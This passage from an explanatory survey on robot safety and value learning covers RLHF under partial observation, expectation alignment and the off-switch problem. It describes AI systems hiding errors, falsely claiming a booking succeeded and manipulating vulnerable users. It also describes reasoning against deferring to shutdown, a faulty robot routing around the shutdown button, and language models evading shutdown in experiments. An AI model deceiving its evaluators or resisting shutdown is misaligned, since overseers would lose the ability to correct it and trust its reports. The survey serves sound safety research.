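Nakamura and colleagues say the robot is guaranteed to avoid failure only "in its representation of the world". If the training images show spilled sweets but no burns, the robot won't rate a spill over a child as worse than one over a table. One version of the calculation also averages over the predicted futures instead of taking the worst. An action with a 99% chance of a safety margin of 1 and a 1% chance of −10 then averages 0.89 and counts as safe. The researchers mention using the worst of several predictions as a more cautious alternative.

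### Limits on speed and force

All these filters can fail. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in which the robot loses sight of someone, mispredicts their movement, gets feedback too late, or can't compute a safe action in time. It therefore argues for robots that do little harm even when they hit someone, with smooth shapes, light moving parts and materials that yield on contact.

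Industrial standards for robots that work alongside people also take this approach. Pagliarani and colleagues report that the standards limit force and pressure for different parts of the body, and that speed limits and minimum distances remain essential. A robot can follow these limits without guessing what anyone wants. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so an arm moving at a quarter of its normal speed hits with a sixteenth of the energy, whether or not the robot predicted that the person would be there.

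Force limits still rest on assumptions about people's bodies. Researchers usually use controlled impacts and slow compression tests to estimate how much force people can tolerate, and Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a robot working near a premature baby would need evidence specific to that baby's vulnerability. Engineers also need an accurate model of the contact to know whether a particular robot arm stays below a limit. Keeping a minimum distance, like using a safety filter, requires working sensors and an assumed top speed for people. A robot that stops or withdraws whenever someone comes near will often be useless for working with people.

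Pagliarani and colleagues' calculations cover blunt impacts and sustained contact, and they say that clamping and heat need separate criteria. The chess robot in Moscow injured its opponent by clamping his finger. A grip too weak to break a child's finger would have protected him even though he moved too early. The coffee robot could stay within every limit on contact force and still scald the girl, because the coffee can reach her without the arm touching her. A lid on the cup would help protect her whatever she did next.

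## People who misjudge what the robot will do

Someone who gives a robot a goal has to predict how the robot will pursue it and what will result. If they predict wrongly, the robot can learn exactly what they asked for and still do something they never wanted. This differs from the Lunar Lander case, where players misjudged gravity while steering the machine themselves, because here the robot acts on its own after the person has made the request.

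### Two models of the same task

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches, so they reward the robot for pressing the wrong one.

Mechergui and Sreedharan represent this with two models of the task, one for the person's beliefs and one for the robot's. The models have the same states but can differ in what the actions do. The person also has a set of *expectations*, each of which is a bound on how much of its time the person expects the robot to spend in certain states. For example, the supervisor expects the robot to spend no time in the unsafe state and some time in the safe one.

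The person then looks for a reward function that will make the robot meet these expectations. A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in the person's own model. It is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks an expectation. (The word here describes a reward, not a human model.)

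Mechergui and Sreedharan prove in Theorem 1 that in some tasks every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. In their proof, which uses the switches, the supervisor will only accept a reward that makes the robot press the switch the supervisor believes is safe, but that switch leads to the unsafe state. They conclude that it makes no sense to speak of one true reward that holds in both models.

The proof works only if the reward depends on which switch the robot presses. If the supervisor could reward the safe end state, the robot would find the right switch, and the same reward would be correct in both models. The theorem is still true, though, as another example shows. Suppose an owner wants a robot to spend about 40% of the day in the kitchen with their elderly father, who would be lonely with much less company and annoyed by much more. The robot has a long schedule and a short one.

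| Schedule | Kitchen time the owner expects | Real kitchen time |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 40% | 60% |
| Short | 20% | 40% |

The long schedule adds 20 percentage points of kitchen time in both models. Any reward that sums values for the robot's location and its choice of schedule will therefore favour the same schedule in both models, by the same amount. The owner will accept only a reward that favours the long schedule, so the robot will spend 60% of the day in the kitchen. A reward that also depended on the hours already spent there would solve the problem, but only if the robot's reward function could include a running count of those hours.

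### Working out what the person expected

The owner's expectation is still correct in the robot's model, even though their reward isn't. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore have the robot infer the owner's expectations from the reward. Their method assumes that the robot knows the owner's model, and that the owner wants it to visit some states and never enter others.

The robot first works out which policies would be optimal under the given reward if the person's model were correct. If any of these policies enters a state, the person can't have meant to forbid that state, or they wouldn't have accepted the reward. For the same reason, they can't have required a state if any of the policies skips it. This leaves the robot with a list of states that may be forbidden and another of states that may be required.

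The robot then searches its own model for a policy that satisfies both lists. If there isn't one, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict, for example, whether it really needs to avoid a certain square. It repeats this until it finds a suitable policy or establishes that none exists.

Treating high-scoring states as goals and low-scoring ones as forbidden would be less reliable, because people often give points for intermediate steps they don't care about in themselves. They also leave out things they think are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

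Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method in five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. In one, the simulated person didn't know about a moving walkway, and in another they were wrong about where the obstacles were. The robot needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task, and took less than four minutes. A comparison method that turned the same two lists into a reward without asking any questions broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

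That comparison is stronger evidence for asking questions in general than for asking these particular ones. The computer also answered every question correctly, but a real person might not understand which square the robot means. And a robot will rarely know exactly what someone wrongly believes about it.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) drops the last assumption and gives the robot a set of models that the person might have. In the paper's example, a tourist who doesn't know that the city has a metro asks for a route to an art museum. They expect to cross the river and walk through the centre, and they don't mention wanting to see these places because they think every route passes through them. A robot that sends them by metro does what they asked, but they miss the places they wanted to see.

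The robot looks for *bottlenecks*, which are states that every successful route passes through in some model the person might have. It includes as many as it can in its own plan, and asks about them only when it can't include them all. Tulli and colleagues choose the questions to keep the expected number as low as possible. The method still relies on people recognising an unstated goal when the robot asks about it, but this is easier than listing all their goals in advance.

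### Judging only what is visible

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a learner infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of results. The people usually see only part of what the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens if the learner assumes that the people saw everything.

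They model a person who forms beliefs about what happened from the visible record, then chooses between results in a noisily rational way. With unlimited data, the learner correctly infers how good each result looks to this person. Write J(π) for the true expected reward of a policy and J_obs(π) for how good it looks on average. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi)$$

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the person overestimates results and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Now compare the policy that looks best with the policy that really is best, and suppose that neither is best by the other's measure. The policy that looks best has less true reward but a higher J_obs, so it must have a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻.

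Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better by making people overestimate it more, and *overjustification* when a policy gives up true reward so that people underestimate it less. They prove (Theorem 4.5) that the best-looking policy must do at least one of these if the same events always produce the same visible record.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs two programs on a computer, and a person reads the log. Installing the first program always works and earns 1 point. Installing the second earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails, and in this version the chance of success is one half. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and it loses 1 extra point for a failure hidden this way.

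If the log doesn't mention the second program, the person thinks the assistant is equally likely to have hidden a failure, for a total of −5 points, or never to have tried, for a total of 1. The person therefore values such a log at −2 points, the average of the two.

| What the assistant does | True average reward | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first program | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
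| Tries the second and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

An assistant trained on this person's choices learns to hide errors. It would learn this even from a more suspicious person, as long as that person thought the chance of a hidden failure was below 83%.

Too much suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the second program works only one time in ten, and the person is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after the first program. Stopping is worth 1 point, but to the person it looks worth −4.4. The assistant instead tries the second program with error messages on, which is worth −2.5 points on average, because a visible failure looks better to the person than silence.

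The gap between J and J_obs would disappear if people knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic and instead try giving the learner a correct model of what people believe. This led to the best policy in three of four small tests where the usual method had learned a worse one. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had hidden error messages, so people's choices couldn't show whether they minded. The learner could therefore assign any reward, even a very high one, to a success with hidden messages.

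### Evidence from language models

Later experiments found similar behaviour in language models that people could plausibly use. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip for a user who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

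In another task, the simulated users talked about personal problems, and only 2% of them rated harmful encouragement well. The model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language changed little.

Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

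The simulated people in these experiments rated the conversation before they could find out what had happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a shopping assistant to test whether later ratings would help. When simulated customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. For example, one model said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed when neither did.

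Liang and colleagues then showed the evaluator a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and real value now rose together. In a study with real people, the assistant trained this way also did better on both measures.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with the assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects received a thumbs-up more often than average.

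This shows that real approval can be highest where the risk is greater, which is a reason not to treat approval as a direct measurement of θ*. It doesn't show that users were deceived, or that training on ratings caused the problem, and Sharma and colleagues note that some people may simply want to defer to an assistant. Instead of relying on approval, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. The monitor examines everything an agent did and penalises deception that the visible result conceals.

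### Preferences that form or change along the way

The supervisor wanted the safe state all along, and the customer wanted an 8K television. In other cases, people may not have a complete preference for the robot to learn.

Suppose the robot asks its owner whether they want their coffee as fast as possible. The owner says yes, and says yes again when asked if they're sure. A robot that assumes people already know their true preferences will stop asking. But the owner is picturing an ordinary morning. If the robot asks whether they would still want the fastest coffee when it means keeping the children out of the living room, the owner may have to think about it for the first time.

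When an owner's preferences are incomplete, their answer to a robot's question is partly a decision, and it may depend on how the robot phrased the question and what it asked before. Two robots could ask the same sensible questions in a different order and converge to different values of θ, and the owner could honestly agree with both. A robot that expects preferences to be incomplete will at least keep asking about cases where the owner can have only one of two things that usually go together, such as fast coffee and a relaxed family.

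A robot can also change what someone wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but each later one scores +100 by his new ones. The total is positive by the third exposure, so a system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

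Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent this. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count.

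| Which preferences count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the robot for making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so the robot gains even more from changing people |
| Those the person has at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds, or make them miserable, as with Derek |
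| Those the person would have had without the robot | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Those at each moment, but the robot may not alter how they develop | Often leaves the robot unable to do anything useful |
| Those at each moment, but the robot looks only one step ahead | Makes the robot less capable, and it can still choose clickbait |
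| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgment, and pursuing those preferences can still change them |
| All sets the person could come to have, each of which must rate the robot's policy at least as high as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

None of the eight succeeds in every example. The numbers alone can't determine whether the influence is good, either. Carroll and colleagues point out that it can seem good in a different story with the same numbers. If Bob had dreaded piano lessons and come to love them, many people would be glad that someone had pushed him.

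The robot may also have to choose between different people's preferences, much as it has to choose between Bob's present and future ones. The owner wants fast coffee and the daughter wants to move around freely, but only the owner gives the robot feedback. Their preferences initially exist independently of the robot, whereas its actions help determine Bob's future preferences.

### Was it ever the true reward?

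Someone who thinks learning θ* is enough can reply that these robots never learned it. The supervisor wanted the safe state and did not care about a particular switch. The person reading the log wanted working software, but the learner inferred a reward for logs that look good.

This reply is correct when people are wrong about facts. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but believe they are good for her health. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people consider future benefits in comparing single steps, a standard learning method mistakes a step's whole expected benefit for its immediate reward.

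The main example works like a queue for an exhibition. Each step in the queue subtracts 1 point, and seeing the exhibition adds 20. Getting back to the queue after a visit takes about 100 steps. The best policy is to queue briefly and go in, which earns about 0.19 points per step.

Suppose the learned reward gives 1 point for being in the queue, because people who join it expect something good. A robot then scores 1 point per step by staying in the queue forever, compared with about 0.2 for visiting the exhibition. Under the true reward it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result, so the learned reward is clearly not θ*.

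In these cases the robot therefore fails to reach θ*, so they don't refute the claim that reaching it would be enough. But they make that claim less useful, because the robot's estimate can converge and fit all the feedback, and the person can sincerely confirm it, even though it is based on their mistake.

Defenders of this reply could repeat it after every accident, saying that the robot can't have had the true reward because the true reward would have prevented the harm. The claim that θ* is enough would then be true by definition, since θ* would just mean whatever reward makes the robot safe. An engineer couldn't use the claim to judge in advance whether a robot was safe, because the only test of whether it had learned θ* would be whether it hurt anyone.

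To avoid this, defenders have to say what θ* is before looking at how the robot behaves. A reasonable standard is what the person would choose if they saw the possible outcomes accurately. By this standard, the robots with the switches and the log learned the wrong reward, while the robot that scalded the daughter had the right one and was wrong only about where she would step.

A designer could have prevented that accident by adding a large penalty for passing behind anyone. But that penalty would compensate for the robot's poor predictions rather than describe what the owner wants, since the owner doesn't mind the robot passing behind someone who will stand still. The accident is therefore still a counterexample to the claim that learning θ* is enough.

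The same standard gives no single answer for Bob, because an accurate picture of his future would appal him before the exposure, but he would approve of it afterwards. Showing people the outcome worked for televisions because buying one doesn't change whether it has the resolution the customer needed. For Bob, somebody has to choose a row of the table before θ* refers to anything, and they can't make that choice from data about his behaviour, however much they have.

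## A shutdown order to a robot with a wrong model

A robot can converge to the wrong θ and become more certain of it over time, so its owner needs a way to stop it. An off switch helps only if the robot doesn't disable it. A robot that values only delivering coffee has a reason to disable the switch, because the robot can't deliver coffee once it is switched off. Some researchers have hoped that a robot that is still unsure what its owner wants would leave the switch alone for the owner's sake, without a special rule about switches.

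### Why an unsure robot would wait

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this hope into a small game. The robot is considering an action worth U points to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for 0 points, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's gain from waiting is

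$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets it act. The second term is the best the robot can do without asking.

Suppose a robot is about to clear its owner's desk. Clearing it is worth 1 point if the owner wants a tidy desk, and −1 if they have laid out their papers in a particular order. The robot thinks the owner wants a tidy desk with probability p, which is at least one half, and expects the owner to make the right decision about the off switch with probability r. Acting at once is worth p − (1 − p) on average, and waiting for the owner's decision is worth pr − (1 − p)(1 − r). Waiting is therefore better than acting by Δ = r − p, so the robot gains by waiting only if it expects the owner to be right more often than its own best guess.

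| Robot's confidence that the owner wants a tidy desk | Gain from waiting if the owner is always right | Gain from waiting if the owner is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.20 |

The last column describes a noisily rational owner with β = ln 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes a mistake, waiting can't lower the expected score, and raises it whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Such a person switches the robot off only when the action is bad, so the robot loses nothing of value by shutting down.

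They also work out the gain for a noisily rational person when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with U, and a correction is when the person overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, like power cuts. Learning shrinks σ² and therefore the first term. The second term remains as long as the person sometimes makes mistakes, so a robot that learns successfully loses its reason to wait.

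Designers can't solve this problem just by making the robot less sure of what the person wants than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, such a robot had more reason to wait for the person's decision but was less useful to the person, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Later papers varied the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed for any beliefs and other kinds of irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns the person's preferences from messages. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot can have a reason to leave the switch alone only if it tracks its uncertainty. A robot that learns only a single best estimate of the preferences therefore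 has no reason to leave the switch alone when the person is fallible, as ordinary people are.

The robot's decision depends on its estimate of r, which may be wrong. Suppose the owner is always right, but the robot assumes the owner is right only 80% of the time. If the robot is 95% confident that it should clear the desk, it does so without waiting, although waiting would have been worth 0.05 points more on average.

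### When each side knows something different

A robot that knows θ* can still need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person may have information that the robot needs to avoid a disastrous plan. In the living room, the owner might see that the daughter is about to step back. But a robot that is sure she will stand still is also sure that its path is good, so it has no reason to wait. To defer in such cases, the robot has to be unsure about everything that affects the value of its action, including what people will do.

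The robot may also know things that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that wants to run code to delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the code is compatible with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

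| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Their best response is to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, which earns the pair 1 point on average. The pair earns 1.75 points if the assistant runs version-1 code without asking and asks only about version-2 code. So even with a perfectly rational person and a shared reward, the assistant sometimes has to act without letting the person decide in order to follow the policy with the lowest regret.

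If the assistant could tell the person everything it had seen, it could always leave the decision to them. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks a person who sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, it stops asking about one of the two kinds of code. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the assistant send a slightly richer message has the same effect.

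### When the robot has finished learning

When the desk robot is 60% confident that its owner wants the desk tidied, it waits for the owner, whom it expects to be right 80% of the time. If it then sees the owner tidy another desk, which is four times as likely if they want this one tidy too than if they don't, the odds rise from 3 to 2 to 6 to 1. That is 86%, which is above 80%, so the robot no longer waits. *Updated deference*, an entry on the website Arbital, calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*, meaning that once an AI has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them.

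If the robot has converged to θ* and understands the situation, its refusal to shut down may do little harm. But a robot that has converged to an error reasons in the same way. The robot that watched the person with the habit ended with odds of 65,536 to 1 in favour of the wrong route. It would wait for someone's decision before taking that route only if it expected that person to be right more than 99.998% of the time.

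A robot that expects to learn more later may resist shutdown even while it is unsure what the person wants. Suppose the desk robot could disable its switch, watch the owner for an afternoon, and then judge correctly with probability 0.95 whether they want a tidy desk. If the robot starts out 60% confident that they do, this plan is worth 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.55 points, whereas waiting for the decision of an owner who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game doesn't cover this case, because the robot in it can learn only from the person's decision about the switch.

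The Arbital entry describes a dilemma for designers who want to keep the robot permanently unsure of what people want. For the robot to defer, it has to believe that people's actions reveal what they want. If they do, the robot can learn from watching people and then stop deferring. If they don't, the robot learns nothing from a shutdown order either. A robot also averages over any uncertainty it can't resolve, and then acts as if the average were its goal. If it can't find out whether people want paperclips or staples, it may make half of each instead of handing over control.

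*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a dispute between two AI safety organisations, Eliezer Yudkowsky's MIRI and Stuart Russell's CHAI. (Russell co-wrote the off-switch paper.) The piece describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to listen to people about colours, but not to their objections to the paperclips.

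The robot's growing confidence is justified only if its starting beliefs and its model of people will lead it to the truth. According to the Arbital entry, a starting point with this guarantee would largely solve the problem of aligning a superintelligent AI, but nobody has found one. Without such a guarantee, the robot's uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to obey a shutdown order when it is confident and wrong, which is the situation the switch is for.

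Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI might not defer to people, either because it doesn't value learning or because it does but isn't certain to learn their actual preferences. The first reason undermines the assumption that the robot values the information in a person's decision. The second applies to any robot that suspects its model of the person is wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that deference weakens if the AI is overconfident or if people's interventions are a poor guide to what they want.

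### A sign error that no order can correct

Carey's 2017 paper also gives a numerical example of a programming error that persists after a shutdown order. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 points if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. Each value of θ has a probability of one half, and only the person knows which is true. There is also a 0.1 probability that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot scores the risky action at 54 points instead of −50 when θ = 1.

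The faulty robot ranks the risky action above the safe one whatever its estimate of θ, because it scores the risky action at 2 or 54 points and the safe one at 1. The error and the harmful value of θ occur together with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and this case contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 points to the expected total. No other case earns more than 2 points, so the rest add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points and the expected total is negative.

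In an extended version of the example, the person has one chance to order the robot to shut down. The faulty robot correctly treats the order as evidence about θ, but it concludes that it should carry on whatever the value of θ.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to, whatever it has inferred. The person first orders the safe action. A working robot takes it and earns 1 point, while a faulty one ignores the order, and the person shuts it down for 0 points. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if there is a path that avoids the shutdown button, the faulty robot takes it, and the loss occurs again.

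Designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes every robot shut down, including the ones that work. A subtler proposal, *utility indifference*, sets the reward for shutting down to exactly what the robot would have expected to get by continuing. In the version Carey tests, the robot calculates this amount when it reaches the button, so whether it goes there at all depends on tiny differences in reward between going and not going.

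| Design | Best expected value the person can achieve |
|---|---|
| Learner that treats a shutdown order as evidence | Below 0 |
| Hard-coded shutdown | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, but the robot can avoid the button | Below 0 |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| The same, with utility indifference, if avoiding the button costs the robot a little | Above 0 |
| The same, with utility indifference, if avoiding the button earns the robot a little | Below 0 |

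The last case could arise if the robot found another use for the button's parts. Making the robot perfectly indifferent at every moment doesn't work either, because its reward would then no longer determine what it does. If it let the person decide every tie, it would have to defer whenever shutdown was possible, and would lose the autonomy that made it useful.

Carey chose the numbers, and a more valuable safe action would make the total positive despite the error. The example shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it will. It is consistent with the theorems about the off-switch and supervision games, which assume that the robot has the right reward formula and only has to learn θ. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when such assumptions have failed.

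Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. Carey also recommends giving the robot a slight incentive to keep the module. Like a safety filter, this module doesn't depend on what the robot has inferred about the person. Carey thinks it feasible to build one into a robot that learns what people want, but doesn't give a design.

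### When no move can change the robot's mind

A robot can be impossible to redirect even if its program has no errors and the person never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. Shape A needs the third and fourth blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns probability b to the person wanting A.

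A standard learner assumes that the person builds as if they were alone. Someone who wants A would then always place their block at the side. Someone who wants B can start with either position, so they would choose the side half the time. If the person places their block at the side, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

At b = 0.2, this is one third. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot concludes that they want B and puts its block at the side, which also completes B. Whenever b is below one third, someone who wants A gets the wrong shape whatever they do. Assuming a higher β doesn't help, because the formula already describes a person who makes no mistakes.

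To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot interpret the person's move as a deliberate signal. The robot imagines a person who can predict how a standard learner would respond, and works out what that person would do. Suppose the imagined learner is noisily rational with β = 1, and each block earns 1 point in the right place and loses 1 point anywhere else. At b = 0.2, this learner puts its block at the side 34% of the time after the person chooses the side, and 88% of the time after the person chooses the top.

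| Person's move | Average score if they want A | Average score if they want B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The person who wants A should put the block at the side, and the person who wants B should now put it on top, because that leaves the robot in less doubt. A robot that has worked this out takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B, so it builds the right shape whatever it believed at first.

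Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this is the best possible strategy when every goal has its own signal, signalling doesn't make the person worse off, and both sides are almost perfectly rational. If the robot expects the person to choose between the moves in the table with β = ln 4, a block at the side raises its belief in A only to 36%. That belief exceeds one half only when β is above about 2.7. The goal also has to be on the robot's list, since no placement can signal a shape the robot has never considered.

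### People who aren't signalling

The remedy replaces one assumption about people with another. A person who wants B and simply builds, without signalling, will still start at the side half the time, and a robot that reads this as a signal will build A. The table shows how often each robot builds the right shape at b = 0.2, for people who make no mistakes.

| Robot | Person who signals | Person who simply builds |
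|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 80% | 80% |
| Robot that reads moves as signals | 100% | 60% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in every game where the person and the robot share a reward, a robot that reads signals into ordinary behaviour never does better than one that misses signals that are there. The proof needs only that each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of person it assumes, and that a person who tries to teach a standard learner does at least as well with it as a person who doesn't.

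They then used recordings of 60 people walking through a simulated grid, where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some participants acted only for themselves, while others knew another person would learn from their demonstration. The standard learner identified the dangerous colours at least as accurately as the signal-reading robot in both groups, although its lead among people trying to teach wasn't statistically significant.

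One reason is that 30% of the would-be teachers behaved more like people who weren't teaching. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the signal-reading robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which would still have put it ahead. The real participants must also have departed from the model in unanticipated ways. A mixed model predicted their behaviour much better but didn't help the robot infer the reward.

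Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that reads signals responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. Milli and Dragan count how often the robot guesses right, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask whether the person has any move that gets them what they want. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the signal-reading robot can learn that the side means A. With the standard learner at b = 0.2, nothing they could learn would help. The 2026 results come from proofs and calculations without human participants, so whether people do learn such conventions remains to be tested.

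### Giving the order priority

If uncertainty can't guarantee that a robot defers, designers can give shutdown orders a special status. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose ranking obedience to a shutdown order above everything else, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second, so that no number of points from the task could outweigh the order. The researchers still want the robot to be uncertain in its ordinary work and to allow for people sometimes being unable to compare two options. A person forced to choose between such options may choose differently each time, which makes them look irrational to the robot and weakens its reason to defer.

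Even with a strict ranking, the robot must recognise the order and know what shutting down means, so the ranking wouldn't help a robot that has Carey's merged actions.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that resistance to shutdown is as hard to avoid as these arguments suggest. His dog wants to eat the unpleasant things it picks up on walks, but drops them when asked. A robot could likewise generally prefer to finish its task but prefer to stop when told to. Thorstad also argues that technical fixes for the shutdown problem tend to make AI systems much less useful, so designers should first establish how serious the problem is. Preferences like the dog's are possible, but Carey's faulty robot lacks them, and a robot that had them might still learn to avoid receiving the order to stop.

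Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad takes this to suggest that clear requests with clear reasons usually work. But a written instruction works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it. Carey's separate module is meant to remove the need for either.

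Obedience alone doesn't make shutdown safe, either. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list three conditions that together ensure that a robot does the person no harm on average:

- *Obedience*: the robot shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- *Vigilance*: the person gives the order whenever, from what they know, stopping would be better than continuing. The robot must not deceive them or withhold information to prevent this.
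- *Caution*: shutting down must not itself leave the person worse off on average. This rules out a robot that makes itself indispensable.

The result follows because a vigilant person gives the order whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the robot then stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the robot always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down does no harm on average.

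A robot could instead decide for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt show that a robot in an assistance game does this correctly if it knows the person's preferences, can reliably shut itself down, knows everything the person has observed, and is working with someone who never orders an unnecessary shutdown. The robot with the hot coffee knows its owner's preferences, but it doesn't know everything the owner has observed if only the owner has noticed the daughter moving. Even a robot that always stops at the right time may ignore orders it considers mistaken. If the person then came to care about being obeyed for its own sake, the robot would fail to satisfy that preference. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are exactly what protects people against such changes of mind, as long as the person remains vigilant afterwards.

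Vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person, so a designer can't fully check them without knowing θ*. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training robots to explain their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. Caution affects how the robot carries the coffee before anyone gives an order. If its arm needs power to keep the cup level, shutting down promptly when ordered would still scald the daughter if the cup were above her head.
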